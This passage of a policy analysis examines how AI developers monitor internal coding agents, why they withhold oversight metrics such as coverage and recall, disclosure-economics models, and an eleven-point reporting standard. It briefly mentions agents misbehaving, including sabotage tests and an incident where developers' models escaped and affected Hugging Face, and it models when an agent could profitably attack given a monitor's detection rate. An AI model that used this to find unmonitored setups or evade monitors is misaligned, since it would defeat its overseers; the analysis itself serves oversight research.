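These are still plans. Phuong and colleagues write that Google DeepMind may find some of the measures too expensive, and that they hope to add the roadmap to its formal safety framework once the roadmap matures. Shah and Flynn write in the accompanying announcement, *Securing the future of AI agents* (2026), that Google constantly measures coverage, recall and time-to-response, but they give no values.

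They do report one completed piece of work, a prototype monitor that reviewed a million coding-agent tasks and passed its findings to people. Most of the flagged events came from agents misunderstanding a request or being too eager to finish it, not from hostile intent. This is useful for designing a monitor, but it can't be used to judge one without the number of flags or an estimate of what the prototype missed. Flynn, who is responsible for security at Google DeepMind, said in an interview reported in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils a plan to protect itself* (2026) that a significant amount of the roadmap was "in place and underway", including access control and monitoring of models' reasoning. He did not say how much of the company's agent traffic these measures covered.

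### OpenAI's perplexity data

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published an unusual set of internal measurements that news reports linked to safety monitoring. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this as a common measure for AI developers.

A language model reads text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average, over all N tokens in a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

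log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual next token).

A lower value means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the test text is a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training.

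This small change in the score accompanied large changes in what the models could do. Pachocki reported that a model at about 0.76 began to solve long-unsolved mathematical problems. But the score covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them, because most of that progress came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki lists this limitation, along with the difficulty of comparing companies that use different test data.

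Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse, and models to become more aware of being tested. Perplexity would help determine when developers had to stop, but it doesn't measure oversight, since a model's score would stay the same if its developer switched off every monitor. Developers would need evidence about recall and robustness to show that they could safely continue.

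### The published figures compared

The table assigns each figure to one of the five levels of claim: a policy exists (1), the measure is in place (2), it operates across a stated scope (3), it catches tested misbehaviour (4), and it would catch a capable system trying to avoid it (5). Where a figure is missing, the table gives the highest level supported by the company's other statements on that point. The table omits Meta and xAI. Pistillo and colleagues cite monitoring figures from OpenAI and Anthropic but none from Meta or xAI, though those two companies may still have published some.

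| Developer | Metric | Value | Scope | Date (2026) | Known independent check | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Coverage | about 99.9% | internal coding traffic | March | none | 3 |
| OpenAI | Alerts | about 1,000 moderate, none at the highest severity | tens of millions of coding sessions over five months | March | none | 3 |
| OpenAI | Recall on real traffic | not published | internal coding traffic | March | none | 3 |
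| OpenAI | Response time | 15 minutes to flag, 3 more to review, then 2.5 hours to stop | one training-run incident | September | none | 4, for one real case |
| Anthropic | Coverage | not published as a percentage | high-risk internal use, "most" of it on monitored platforms | August | METR reviewed the risk report | 2 |
| Anthropic | Flags | about 100,000 a week | most-used internal platform | August–September | METR reviewed the risk report | 3 |
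| Anthropic | Human reviews | about 50 a week, almost always within a week of the transcript | most-used internal platform | August | METR reviewed the risk report | 3 |
| Anthropic | Share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer | not published | offline monitoring | August | none | 3 |
| Google | Coverage | not published; target rises to about 99% | internal agent traffic | June | none | 2 |
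| Google | Recall | not published; target is "virtually all egregious harms" | internal agent traffic | June | none | 1 |
| Google | Time from flag to investigation | not published; target falls from one week to 24 hours or less | internal agent traffic | June | none | 1 |
| Google | Tasks reviewed by prototype monitor | one million | coding-agent tasks | June | none | 2 |

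## Why organisations withhold oversight metrics, and what silence shows

When a developer doesn't publish an oversight metric, readers can't tell whether the developer is protecting something, is hiding a bad result, or never took the measurement. Companies have stated some of their reasons publicly. Outsiders infer other reasons from what a company stands to gain by keeping quiet, and these inferences deserve less weight than the stated reasons, even when they are plausible.

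### Helping a model or an attacker avoid oversight

The security argument assumes that an AI agent, or a person who has taken control of one, could use published information to avoid oversight. An agent can get this information because models learn from public text and many agents can search the web. If the information shows where oversight is weak, the agent can act there.

After OpenAI released its March 2026 figures, a reader raised this concern in a discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The reader asked how OpenAI had weighed the risk of publishing its monitoring rate, given that future models might know about the monitors, pursue long-term aims and want to escape detection. The reader also raised the main objection, that a capable model would probably assume the company was monitoring everything anyway. An OpenAI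 researcher who had worked on the monitor, apparently the one who had shared the post, favoured publishing the rate. The researcher replied that other developers seemed to be doing worse at monitoring and that making it an industry norm mattered more on balance. This was one employee's judgement, not company policy.

Knowing the detection rate could also discourage an agent. Suppose an agent gains G if it gets away with an attack and loses L if oversight catches it, which happens with probability d. Attacking is worthwhile only if

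(1 − d) × G > d × L, or d < G ÷ (G + L).

If the agent would lose three times as much from failure as it would gain from success, it should attack only when the detection rate d is below 25%. Publishing a true detection rate of 65% would deter this agent, while publishing a rate of 10% would encourage it. Disclosure is therefore likely to harm security most at companies with the weakest oversight, although a company that catches only 10% of attacks needs to improve detection more urgently than it needs to decide what to publish.

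The argument for secrecy applies much more strongly to details of how a monitor works than to aggregate results. An agent that knows the share of all sessions a company monitors, or the share of seeded tests it catches, still doesn't know which of its actions would go unnoticed. The monitor's instructions, the score at which it raises an alert and the tools it can't observe would be more useful to the agent. So would the seeded cases, which would also lose much of their value as tests once models had trained on them. The US Internal Revenue Service makes a similar distinction when it publishes the share of tax returns it audits but keeps secret the scoring formula that helps it choose them.

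In its March post, OpenAI gave the aggregate figure of 99.9% but also said that the gap was mainly in custom and local setups. An agent looking for somewhere unmonitored to work would learn more from that detail than from the percentage.

Some useful figures fall between the two. GovAI's proposed breakdown of coverage by type of deployment, for example, could show an agent which deployments to target, and recall for each kind of attack could show it which attacks to try. A developer could reduce the risk by grouping deployments according to the damage their agents could do, without naming the systems, or by fixing a serious gap before publishing the figure that reveals it.

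Withholding figures from the public may also do little to hide them from the company's own agents. Some of these agents have access to production code and safety evaluations, so they could learn far more about a monitor from internal files than from a published percentage. The company would need to restrict that access whether or not it published the figures.

A similar dispute surrounds government testing. Semafor reported that the White House had discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic for assessing the cybersecurity risks of their most powerful models, but did not plan to release the details. The article objects that regulators don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, though it accepts that a government would want to keep some knowledge of cyber capabilities private. Carmakers can sometimes exploit what they know about a test, as Volkswagen did by programming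 diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. The comparison with cars is therefore a stronger argument for publishing the standard and the results than for publishing every test case.

### Revealing trade secrets

An oversight metric could reveal a trade secret if competitors could learn something valuable from it that they couldn't otherwise find out. Raw counts can reveal such information. Anthropic's flag figures imply a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts, which could help a competitor estimate how heavily Anthropic relies on agents for its research. A competitor might also want to copy the design of a cheap and accurate monitor.

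A percentage reveals much less, and companies have voluntarily published numbers that look more sensitive. Competitors can use OpenAI's perplexity data, for example, to judge how well its pretraining is going. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company was providing "a lot of transparency into our pretraining progress". A competitor seems unlikely to learn more of commercial value from a monitor's recall.

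OpenAI has said that it wants safeguards like its coding monitor to become standard across the industry, which suggests that it doesn't regard the basic method as a competitive advantage. A company could still argue that publishing one secret doesn't oblige it to publish another. Where volumes are sensitive, a developer can publish a ratio with a rounded total, as OpenAI did when it referred to tens of millions of sessions. It would still need to give the exact number of seeded tests so that readers can judge the sampling error, but they couldn't work out the volume of ordinary work from that number.

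Companies can also use confidentiality rules to control information that has little commercial value. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026 for what it said were violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe that OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without knowing what information was involved. Whichever account is right, fear of dismissal could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

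### Creating legal liability

A published figure is a factual claim that a company may have to defend in court. If a developer reports 95% recall and one of its agents later causes damage that the monitor missed, investors or customers might argue that the figure misled them. Publishing nothing can be safer. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a pure omission can't support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), a central rule against securities fraud, although a half-truth can. A company that publishes its excellent coverage but not its poor recall could therefore take a greater legal risk than one that publishes neither.

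This motive is an inference from the law, but it becomes more plausible as developers prepare to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware reports in *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* that Anthropic's prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors. A warning this general stays true whether Anthropic's monitors catch nearly all misbehaviour or hardly any, so investors can't use it to judge the company's oversight.

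A developer can reduce the legal risk by claiming only what it measured. The statement that a monitor caught 95 of 100 seeded cases of a specified kind in June remains true even if the monitor misses a real attack in July. OpenAI qualified at least one result in this way, after reporting that its latest monitor performed perfectly in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI added that the test was easier for the monitor than real deployment in several respects. This caveat reduces the legal risk and also helps keep readers from taking the perfect score as a claim about all sabotage.

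Silence may also protect a company from liability for negligence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that when AI developers lack transparency, it is hard to verify their safety claims and to establish appropriate liability. If a company published no metrics, an injured person would have no false figure to cite and might also struggle to show that its oversight was negligent. This is a good explanation of why a company might prefer silence, but it gives others little reason to accept it.

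Vague standards can offer similar protection. After the Hugging Face incident, a reporter asked OpenAI whether the models involved had met the "critical" standard in its own risk policy. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes one expert who thought they had, on a plain reading. But the standard requires a model to find previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", which leaves room for dispute. OpenAI didn't answer the question, but said it was conducting a review and would then publish a technical report, which it did the following month. Silence early in an investigation is therefore weak evidence that a company intends to hide what happened.

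### Immature measures that readers cannot compare

Evaluators doubt how much their results mean. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, adds that results become more variable as evaluators move from testing a model to testing a whole system or several agents together. A developer might reasonably worry that readers would trust an early figure too much, or rank companies by numbers that measure different things, such as the shares of activity that OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff review.

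These doubts apply mainly to tests that try to predict behaviour, including seeded tests of recall. They are a poor reason to withhold coverage or response times, which a company can calculate from its own logs. To report how many sessions its monitor examined last month, for example, a developer only has to count them, define a session and explain which activity it left out.

Even a rough estimate of recall can be useful if the developer explains the method. A developer could repeat the same kind of test every quarter to show whether its monitor was improving, even if no other developer ran that test. It would need to write new cases each time, because engineers could otherwise tune the monitor to the old ones.

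Comparing companies requires shared definitions, which are unlikely to develop while few companies publish anything. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a single standard for internal-use risk reports that would suit the frameworks of California, New York and the European Union. A shared format would let readers see where companies had defined their measurements differently, though it wouldn't make those measurements comparable.

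### Gaming a published target

People who have a strong incentive to improve a number may do so without improving what it is supposed to measure. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. David Dranove and colleagues found a clear case in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), which studied public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania. The report cards gave doctors and hospitals an incentive to avoid difficult patients, so they chose healthier ones to operate on. Outcomes for sicker patients got worse.

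A developer under pressure to report high recall could fill its seeded tests with crude sabotage. A 30-minute limit for dealing with alerts could lead staff to dismiss difficult ones just before time runs out. In both cases the published figure would improve while oversight stayed the same or got worse.

But employees can also game internal targets, and outsiders are then less likely to notice. Google DeepMind has published its targets for coverage and response time despite the risk of gaming. A developer can instead publish past results without setting a target. This weakens the incentive to game the metrics, but doesn't remove it if customers or investors reward high scores.

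Developers can make the metrics harder to game by publishing recall alongside the false positive rate and by sending seeded cases through to human reviewers. They could also let someone outside the monitoring team choose the seeded cases, since that person would have less to gain from making them easy. The heart surgery study is a good reason to take these precautions, but only weakly supports keeping everything secret.

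### The cost of measurement and employee privacy

Some measurements take a lot of work. If an engineer took four hours to build each seeded case and a reviewer took ten minutes to check it, the 300 tests needed to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1% would take 1,250 hours, or about eight months of one person's time. Testing ten kinds of misbehaviour separately would take more than six years. That is still a modest amount of work for a company running tens of thousands of agents, but the total grows quickly if the company repeats the tests for each new model and deployment.

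Google DeepMind warns that parts of its roadmap may prove too expensive. That is a reason not to build a defence, but it doesn't explain withholding the results of one that already exists. Publishing coverage should cost little once a company has a monitoring system, because running the system requires knowing which sessions it examined. In the LessWrong discussion, the OpenAI researcher wrote that the company checks every session several times with different monitors, including older models. Counting the results costs little compared with running those checks.

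Employee privacy is a better reason for withholding transcripts than for withholding metrics. Monitoring an agent also monitors the people who use it, since transcripts contain their instructions, unfinished work and mistakes. A coverage rate for thousands of employees identifies none of them. But if a company reports one serious alert on a sensitive project with only three people, their colleagues may be able to guess whose session it was. Statistical agencies avoid this problem by merging small groups or leaving out very small counts, and AI developers could do the same.

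### Numbers that are bad or do not exist

Some figures are missing because nobody has produced them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (November 2025) found no public control plan at either Anthropic or OpenAI. Some of both companies' commitments applied only once models became more capable. Anthropic said that once AI could fully automate the work of junior researchers, it would explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. OpenAI's policy called for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployments once a model reached the policy's "High" level for cybersecurity. A company may not have measured safeguards that its policy did not yet require.

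OpenAI has said that it doesn't know how often its monitor misses misbehaviour in real traffic. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion asked how the company was testing the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The OpenAI researcher answered that a model would first have to come up with such an attack, and that current models' reasoning seemed easy to monitor. The researcher added that attacking the monitor was now a high priority. OpenAI therefore seems to have had no results from such tests to withhold. Semafor's article on the White House framework similarly suggests that the government isn't concealing a way to certify models as safe, because no such method exists yet.

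The suspicion that the numbers exist but are bad is based mostly on inference. Tom's Hardware reports that several employees at frontier AI companies worry that executives will choose profit over safety. Their concern was about releasing powerful models, so it is only indirect evidence about why a company might withhold a monitor's recall.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published information that embarrasses them, including accounts of failed safeguards and the very small number of flags that Anthropic's staff review. A company determined to hide all bad news would not have done this. But an incident report usually describes one failure that the company has found and may have fixed, while a low recall rate implies many failures that it hasn't found. A company could therefore be willing to publish incident reports but not a low recall rate.

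A number can also be missing because someone expected it to be bad. A manager who thinks a monitor would fail a difficult test has a reason not to run it, and if nobody runs it, the company can truthfully say that it has no result.

### Why silence can reveal bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an analysis of what buyers should conclude when a seller could disclose something and doesn't. In their simplest case, every firm knows the quality of its product and can reveal it truthfully at no cost. Buyers know that the firm has this information, and firms want buyers to think as highly of them as possible. Under these conditions, buyers should treat silence as a sign of the worst quality.

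Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and every value is equally likely. If all firms stayed silent, buyers would assume an average quality of 50, so every firm above 50 would do better by disclosing. Once those firms disclosed, buyers would know that the silent ones were between 0 and 50 and assume an average of 25, so every firm above 25 would disclose too. The average would then fall to 12.5, then 6.25, and after ten rounds to about 0.05. In the end, only a firm with a quality of zero would have no reason to disclose.

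The same result follows from looking at the firm on the borderline between silence and disclosure. Call its quality t. Since all silent firms are below t, buyers assume that their average quality is t/2. The borderline firm must do equally well either way, so

t = t/2, which is true only if t = 0.

If these conditions held for AI oversight, readers should treat every missing recall figure as close to zero. But companies' reasons for withholding metrics make that conclusion unsafe, and two later models show how unsafe it is.

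### What changes when disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added the possibility that disclosure might harm the firm. The paper considered managers whose information could help competitors, but disclosure could equally weaken security or create a risk of being sued.

If disclosure costs 10 points, a firm of quality t that discloses ends up with t − 10. If it stays silent, it is worth t/2 to buyers as before. The borderline firm satisfies

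t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20.

Only firms with quality above 20 disclose. A firm at 15, for example, would have only 5 left after paying to disclose, but buyers would value it at 10 if it stayed silent. Silence still indicates lower quality, since silent firms average 10 and disclosing firms average 60.

More generally, a cost of c gives a threshold of 2c. When the cost reaches 50, the threshold reaches 100 and even the best firms stay silent, so buyers learn nothing from silence. A company that cites security or trade secrets is in effect claiming a high cost, so the size of that cost matters as much as its existence. The cost of publishing an aggregate coverage rate is probably low, so silence about it should count against a company more than silence about the monitor's design.

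### What changes when the firm may have no measurement

In the model in Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), disclosure costs a firm nothing, but buyers don't know whether the firm has the information. Firms that have no measurement can't prove that they have none, so firms with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

Suppose half of all firms have no measurement. On average, their quality is 50. The other half know their quality and stay silent if it is below t. For every 100 firms, the silent group then contains:

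- 50 firms without a measurement, with an average quality of 50
- t/2 firms with a measurement below t, with an average quality of t/2.

Buyers value a silent firm at the average for the whole group. The borderline firm again does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so its quality equals that average:

t = (50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2) ÷ (50 + t/2).

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t = 100 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 41.4.

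Firms that have measured their quality stay silent if it is below about 41. Of every 100 firms, about 71 are silent, but only 21 of those are hiding a result. A reader who accused a silent firm of hiding a result would be wrong about 70% of the time, even though the firms that do hide one have an average quality of only about 21.

If only 10% of firms lacked a measurement, the threshold would fall to about 24. Evidence that a company has measured something should therefore make readers more suspicious when it doesn't publish the result. Google says that it constantly measures recall, whereas OpenAI had no reliable estimate for real traffic in March. At that time, Google's silence about recall was a worse sign than OpenAI's, unless disclosure itself would have burdened Google more.

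Both explanations can apply at once. If disclosure costs 10 and half of firms lack a measurement, the borderline firm's quality minus 10 must equal the average quality of the silent group. The threshold then rises to about 52, so even a firm with slightly better than average oversight would keep quiet.

### Where AI oversight departs from these models

These models assume that anything a firm discloses is true. Outsiders can rarely check a published oversight metric, so a company with poor oversight might be able to publish a good number. Penalties for false statements discourage this, but a good number still deserves less trust than it would in the models, and a company with excellent oversight gains less by publishing one.

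Companies also have more choice about what to disclose than the models allow. In the models, quality is a single number, but a real company can choose whether to report coverage of sessions or of actions, and whether to report results from an easy seeded test or a hard one. It can publish whichever figures look best without saying anything false, so even when a company has published several, readers need to consider which ones it has left out.

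In all three models, firms benefit when people think their quality is higher. That benefit may be small for internal oversight. A customer who wants a good coding assistant gains little from better monitoring of the developer's own agents, and the harm from an agent that escapes may fall on an unrelated company, as it did on Hugging Face. If each extra point of perceived quality were worth only half a point to the firm, a disclosure cost of 10 would keep all firms below 40 silent, rather than only those below 20. If it were worth a fifth of a point, no firm would disclose. Even companies that do oversight well can therefore stay silent because demand for it is weak.

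Readers may also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021), participants who received no information were not sceptical enough about what the other side was withholding. When an audience makes this mistake, a firm with a poor result loses less by keeping quiet.

Verrecchia's model assumes the same disclosure cost for every firm, but the cost of publishing an oversight metric probably varies. Publishing a low detection rate could encourage an attack, so the security cost is higher for firms with weak oversight. If the cost fell steadily from 20 for the worst firm to zero for the best, the disclosure threshold would be about 29 instead of 20, and the silent firms would still be the worst ones. Trade secrets could instead raise the cost for firms with strong oversight.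 If the best monitors were also the most valuable to copy, some of the silent firms might have excellent oversight.

In Dye's model, chance determines whether a firm has a measurement, but AI developers decide what to measure. If a test is cheap and the company has had plenty of time to run it, the lack of a result is a bad sign, because a company confident in its monitor would have less reason to avoid the test. This inference is weaker for a monitor's recall against attackers who adapt to it, because nobody yet knows how to measure this well.

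Readers therefore can't use the thresholds of 20 and 41 to judge how good a particular company's oversight is. Nobody knows the real distribution of quality, and there are only a few frontier developers, so an average across many imaginary firms is weak evidence about any real one.

A company could make its silence easier to interpret without publishing the metric. It could say whether it has measured recall, when it last did so and why it is withholding the result. This would barely help an agent trying to avoid the monitor. But a company with a bad result would be tempted to say it had not measured recall, so someone with access to its records would have to check the answer.

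## What a standard for releasing oversight evidence would require

A company can mislead people with a true number. For example, it could accurately report that it monitors 99% of agent sessions while monitoring none of its most dangerous agents. One way to design a reporting standard is to list the ways a true figure can mislead, then require whatever would prevent each one. This produces eleven requirements.

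1. **A stated denominator, with exclusions.** METR found in its pilot assessment that Anthropic's monitoring left out agent traffic outside Claude Code, the company's coding agent, according to the paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues. Even complete coverage of Claude Code sessions would have told readers nothing about that traffic. Developers should say what they leave out and estimate how much of it there is. Vague wording doesn't do this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, applies to models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", so readers can't tell which internal uses it covers.
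2. **Fixed definitions.** If a company starts counting each subagent as a separate session, its total could double overnight without its agents doing any more work. When a definition changes, the developer should publish the figure both ways for one period.
3. **The test method and who designed it.** Engineers who write seeded tests for their own monitor may write ones it can catch, even without meaning to. Readers need to know who wrote the cases, what they knew about the monitor, and whether the cases went on to human reviewers.
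4. **Sample size and uncertainty.** A recall of 95% could come from 19 catches in 20 tests or from 1,900 in 2,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 99% in the first case and from 94% to 96% in the second.
5. **Results by level of risk.** A single coverage figure can hide a gap among the agents with the most access. Charnock and colleagues list the activity they most want assessors to check, including subagent calls, evaluation runs and work that touches production systems, model weights or training infrastructure. Developers could use the same categories in their reports.
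6. **Failures and known gaps.** A monitor can have a good average and one serious hole that the company already knows about. IAPS wants developers to present the strongest counterarguments to their own safety conclusions, and to report worrying behaviour by agents even if it caused no serious harm.
7. **Changes since the last report.** A recall figure goes out of date when the company replaces either the monitor or the agents. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. A result from an earlier model would therefore be weak evidence about Astra.
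8. **A fixed schedule.** Suppose a monitor's true recall is 80% and its developer tests it every month with 50 new cases. Through luck alone, the best month of the year will show a recall of about 89% on average. A company that can choose when to report could publish that month.
9. **Correction of errors.** If a company quietly replaces a wrong figure, a reader who compares two reports may mistake the correction for a real change. The developer should keep the old version available and explain what was wrong with it.
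10. **A named responsible officer.** A senior person should confirm that the figures are complete and that the company hasn't left out a worse result from the same tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer, and notes that it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's leadership.
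11. **An independent check.** The other requirements make a true number harder to misread, but a dishonest company could meet most of them with false numbers. The developer should say which figures an outside assessor recalculated, from which records, and which figures nobody outside the company has checked.

### What existing proposals ask for

Two proposals from 2026 deal directly with internal deployments. In the first, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock and colleagues list questions about models' capabilities, how the company uses them, its safeguards and its governance. They would start with four that they think offer a large benefit at little cost or risk to the company:

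- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What proportion of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

Most of these questions call for a description, and only the last calls for an oversight metric. Even the longer list has no question about a monitor's coverage or recall. A company could answer all four without providing evidence that its monitor catches anything.

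IAPS asks for more measurement in its guide to internal-use risk reports. If a developer uses AI monitors, it should report what fraction of known bad behaviours they flag and how often they raise false alarms. It should also report the results of tests in which models try to defeat the whole set of safeguards. But IAPS doesn't specifically ask for the share of agent activity that is monitored either. A developer could therefore follow both proposals without publishing what share of its evaluations run unmonitored, as the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident did.

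The proposals also differ on what should trigger a new report. IAPS wants a comprehensive update within 14 days if something has significantly undermined the developer's argument that internal use is safe, and a quarterly report in any case. Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever internal use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They accept that frequent triggers could tempt developers to rush. In both proposals, the developer judges whether a change is large enough to count. The developer would have less discretion if it had to name a trigger in advance, such as coverage falling below 80% for agents that can reach model weights.

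Proposals also disagree about which models and uses developers should report. IAPS would generally let developers concentrate on their most capable or highest-risk internal model, which keeps reports manageable. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report any new use of internal models on privileged tasks, even if the developers think their existing safety argument covers it. The second approach suits oversight metrics better, because a company can start using an existing model somewhere its monitor doesn't run.

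IAPS would have developers organise their evidence as a safety case, a format that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. In the IAPS version, a developer presents evidence on whether the model is able to cause harm, whether it is inclined to, and whether it would get the opportunity, a question on which monitoring provides evidence.

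This format lets readers see how much depends on the monitor. A recall of 60% might be enough for a model that couldn't do serious damage, but would be far too low for one that could. IAPS warns that arguments based on a model's lack of ability are the most likely to weaken over time, so a recall figure that seems adequate today may be too low for the next model.

The IAPS approach could let weak oversight pass because its safety case has to show only that internal use doesn't add meaningfully more risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools already pose. Charnock and colleagues worry about developers similarly pointing to competitors with weaker governance to justify not improving their own. Such comparisons can be useful, but developers should publish their actual coverage and recall alongside them.

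### STREAM as a model

The best existing template for such a standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, though it covers a different kind of testing. In it, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out how developers should report tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies.

STREAM has 28 criteria, each with a minimum requirement and an additional requirement for full credit. For example, a developer meets the minimum on uncertainty by giving a confidence interval or similar measure, and earns full credit by also saying how many times it ran the test. A report scores one point for fully satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it. To find unclear wording, the researchers had five people use a nearly finished version of STREAM to score two recent model reports,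 then revised it.

Several of the criteria would be easy to apply to oversight metrics. A developer has to say how many test questions it used and, if it took them from a longer test, how it chose them. It must also explain what score would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and for full credit it must say whether it set that threshold before running the test. A company testing a monitor could state in advance that recall below 70% would count as failure. Otherwise it could measure 65% and then set the threshold at 60%.

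STREAM also requires all the information to be in a single document. Anthropic's oversight figures would not currently meet this requirement, because readers have to combine a risk report with a later post to work out what share of transcripts its monitors flag.

The criteria on how hard the testers tried need more adaptation. STREAM requires developers to describe their prompts, the tools they gave the model and any attempts to get around its safeguards, because a half-hearted capability test makes the model look less dangerous than it is. When the test is of oversight, a half-hearted attack makes the monitor look better than it is, so the developer should describe how long the attackers worked, how many attempts they made and whether they had read the monitor's instructions.

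STREAM's checklist has no items on a reporting schedule, corrections or a responsible officer. This makes sense for a document that is released with a new model and describes completed tests. Oversight continues every day, and its quality can change between model releases, so a standard for oversight would need all three.

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM rates how tests are reported, not how good the tests are. A developer could score well by fully describing a very poor test, though an expert could tell from the description that it was poor.

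### What each audience should receive

Publishing some of the evidence would help an agent or an attacker. The usual solution is tiered release, in which the public gets a summary, regulators get a fuller report, and outside assessors can examine the underlying records. Parts of this already happen. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) observe in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that several developers share many details of their tests with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes.

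Charnock and colleagues and IAPS both favour a public summary with sensitive details removed. IAPS also proposes a separate confidential annex on threats from employees, because a malicious insider could exploit information about how the company vets staff and controls access. It advises developers to consider that a misbehaving AI system might read what they publish. But it says confidentiality alone shouldn't be a reason to withhold important safety information from a regulator legally authorised to see it.

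Deciding who should set the boundaries between tiers is difficult. Charnock and colleagues leave this to developers until the risks of disclosure are better understood, but a developer could then label a bad result as sensitive. A standard could prevent some of this by accepting only reasons based on how the information could be used, such as helping an agent find unmonitored work. Damage to confidence in the company would not be an acceptable reason.

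Such a strict standard has a drawback. Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to publish can discourage companies from examining their own practices closely, and that confidential reviews can make them more open. As a compromise, the standard could let assessors keep their working discussions with staff private but require the company to publish the final metrics, even if they are unflattering.

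Readers also need to know when something is missing. IAPS points out that if developers don't explain their omissions, nobody can distinguish a deliberate one from a gap in the assessment. STREAM includes a helpful example, a sample test answer in which two of the redactions have labels giving the type of content removed and its approximate length, such as four protocol steps of about 600 words. It also lets developers withhold sensitive details without losing credit if they give them to an independent body, which then provides a statement for the public report. Combining these ideas, a redaction notice for oversight evidence should state:

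- what kind of information is missing, and roughly how much
- what someone could do with it
- who outside the company has seen the full version
- whether that person thinks the missing material weakens the published conclusion
- when the company will reconsider the redaction.

It is easier to see how the tiers would work by applying them to three pieces of evidence.

A monitor's prompts, the written instructions on what to look for, shouldn't be public because an agent could use them to evade the monitor. The public report can list the broad kinds of misbehaviour the monitor looks for and give the date the company last changed the prompts. A regulator rarely needs the text of the prompts, and every extra copy could leak. Assessors need the text to check that the public list is accurate, but they can read it on the company's own systems.

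Publishing exact coverage figures is mostly safe for broad groups of agents but riskier for individual named systems. The public should therefore get exact percentages for agents grouped into a few broad levels of access, and the regulator should get the figures for each system. Assessors should be able to recalculate both from the logs.

An unresolved weakness is the hardest of the three. Suppose assessors discover a type of sabotage that the monitor almost always misses, and the company can't fix the monitor yet. Publishing a description would help an agent exploit the weakness, but saying nothing would leave the public with a recall figure the company knows is misleading. The company should tell the public that a serious weakness exists, when it learned of it and which published figures it affects. It should immediately give the regulator a full description of the weakness and of its temporary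 precautions, and assessors should be able to test the eventual fix.

Security researchers who find a software flaw often give the maker a deadline to fix it before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. The deadline works because companies can usually repair software in that time, but a weakness in an AI monitor may have no known fix. Requiring a company that misses the deadline to reduce the affected agents' permissions would be safer than publishing instructions for evading the monitor.

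### A vague claim rewritten

The claim "we monitor almost all internal agent activity" meets none of the eleven requirements. The following example shows what a company could publish instead. The company, Example AI, and all the figures are invented.

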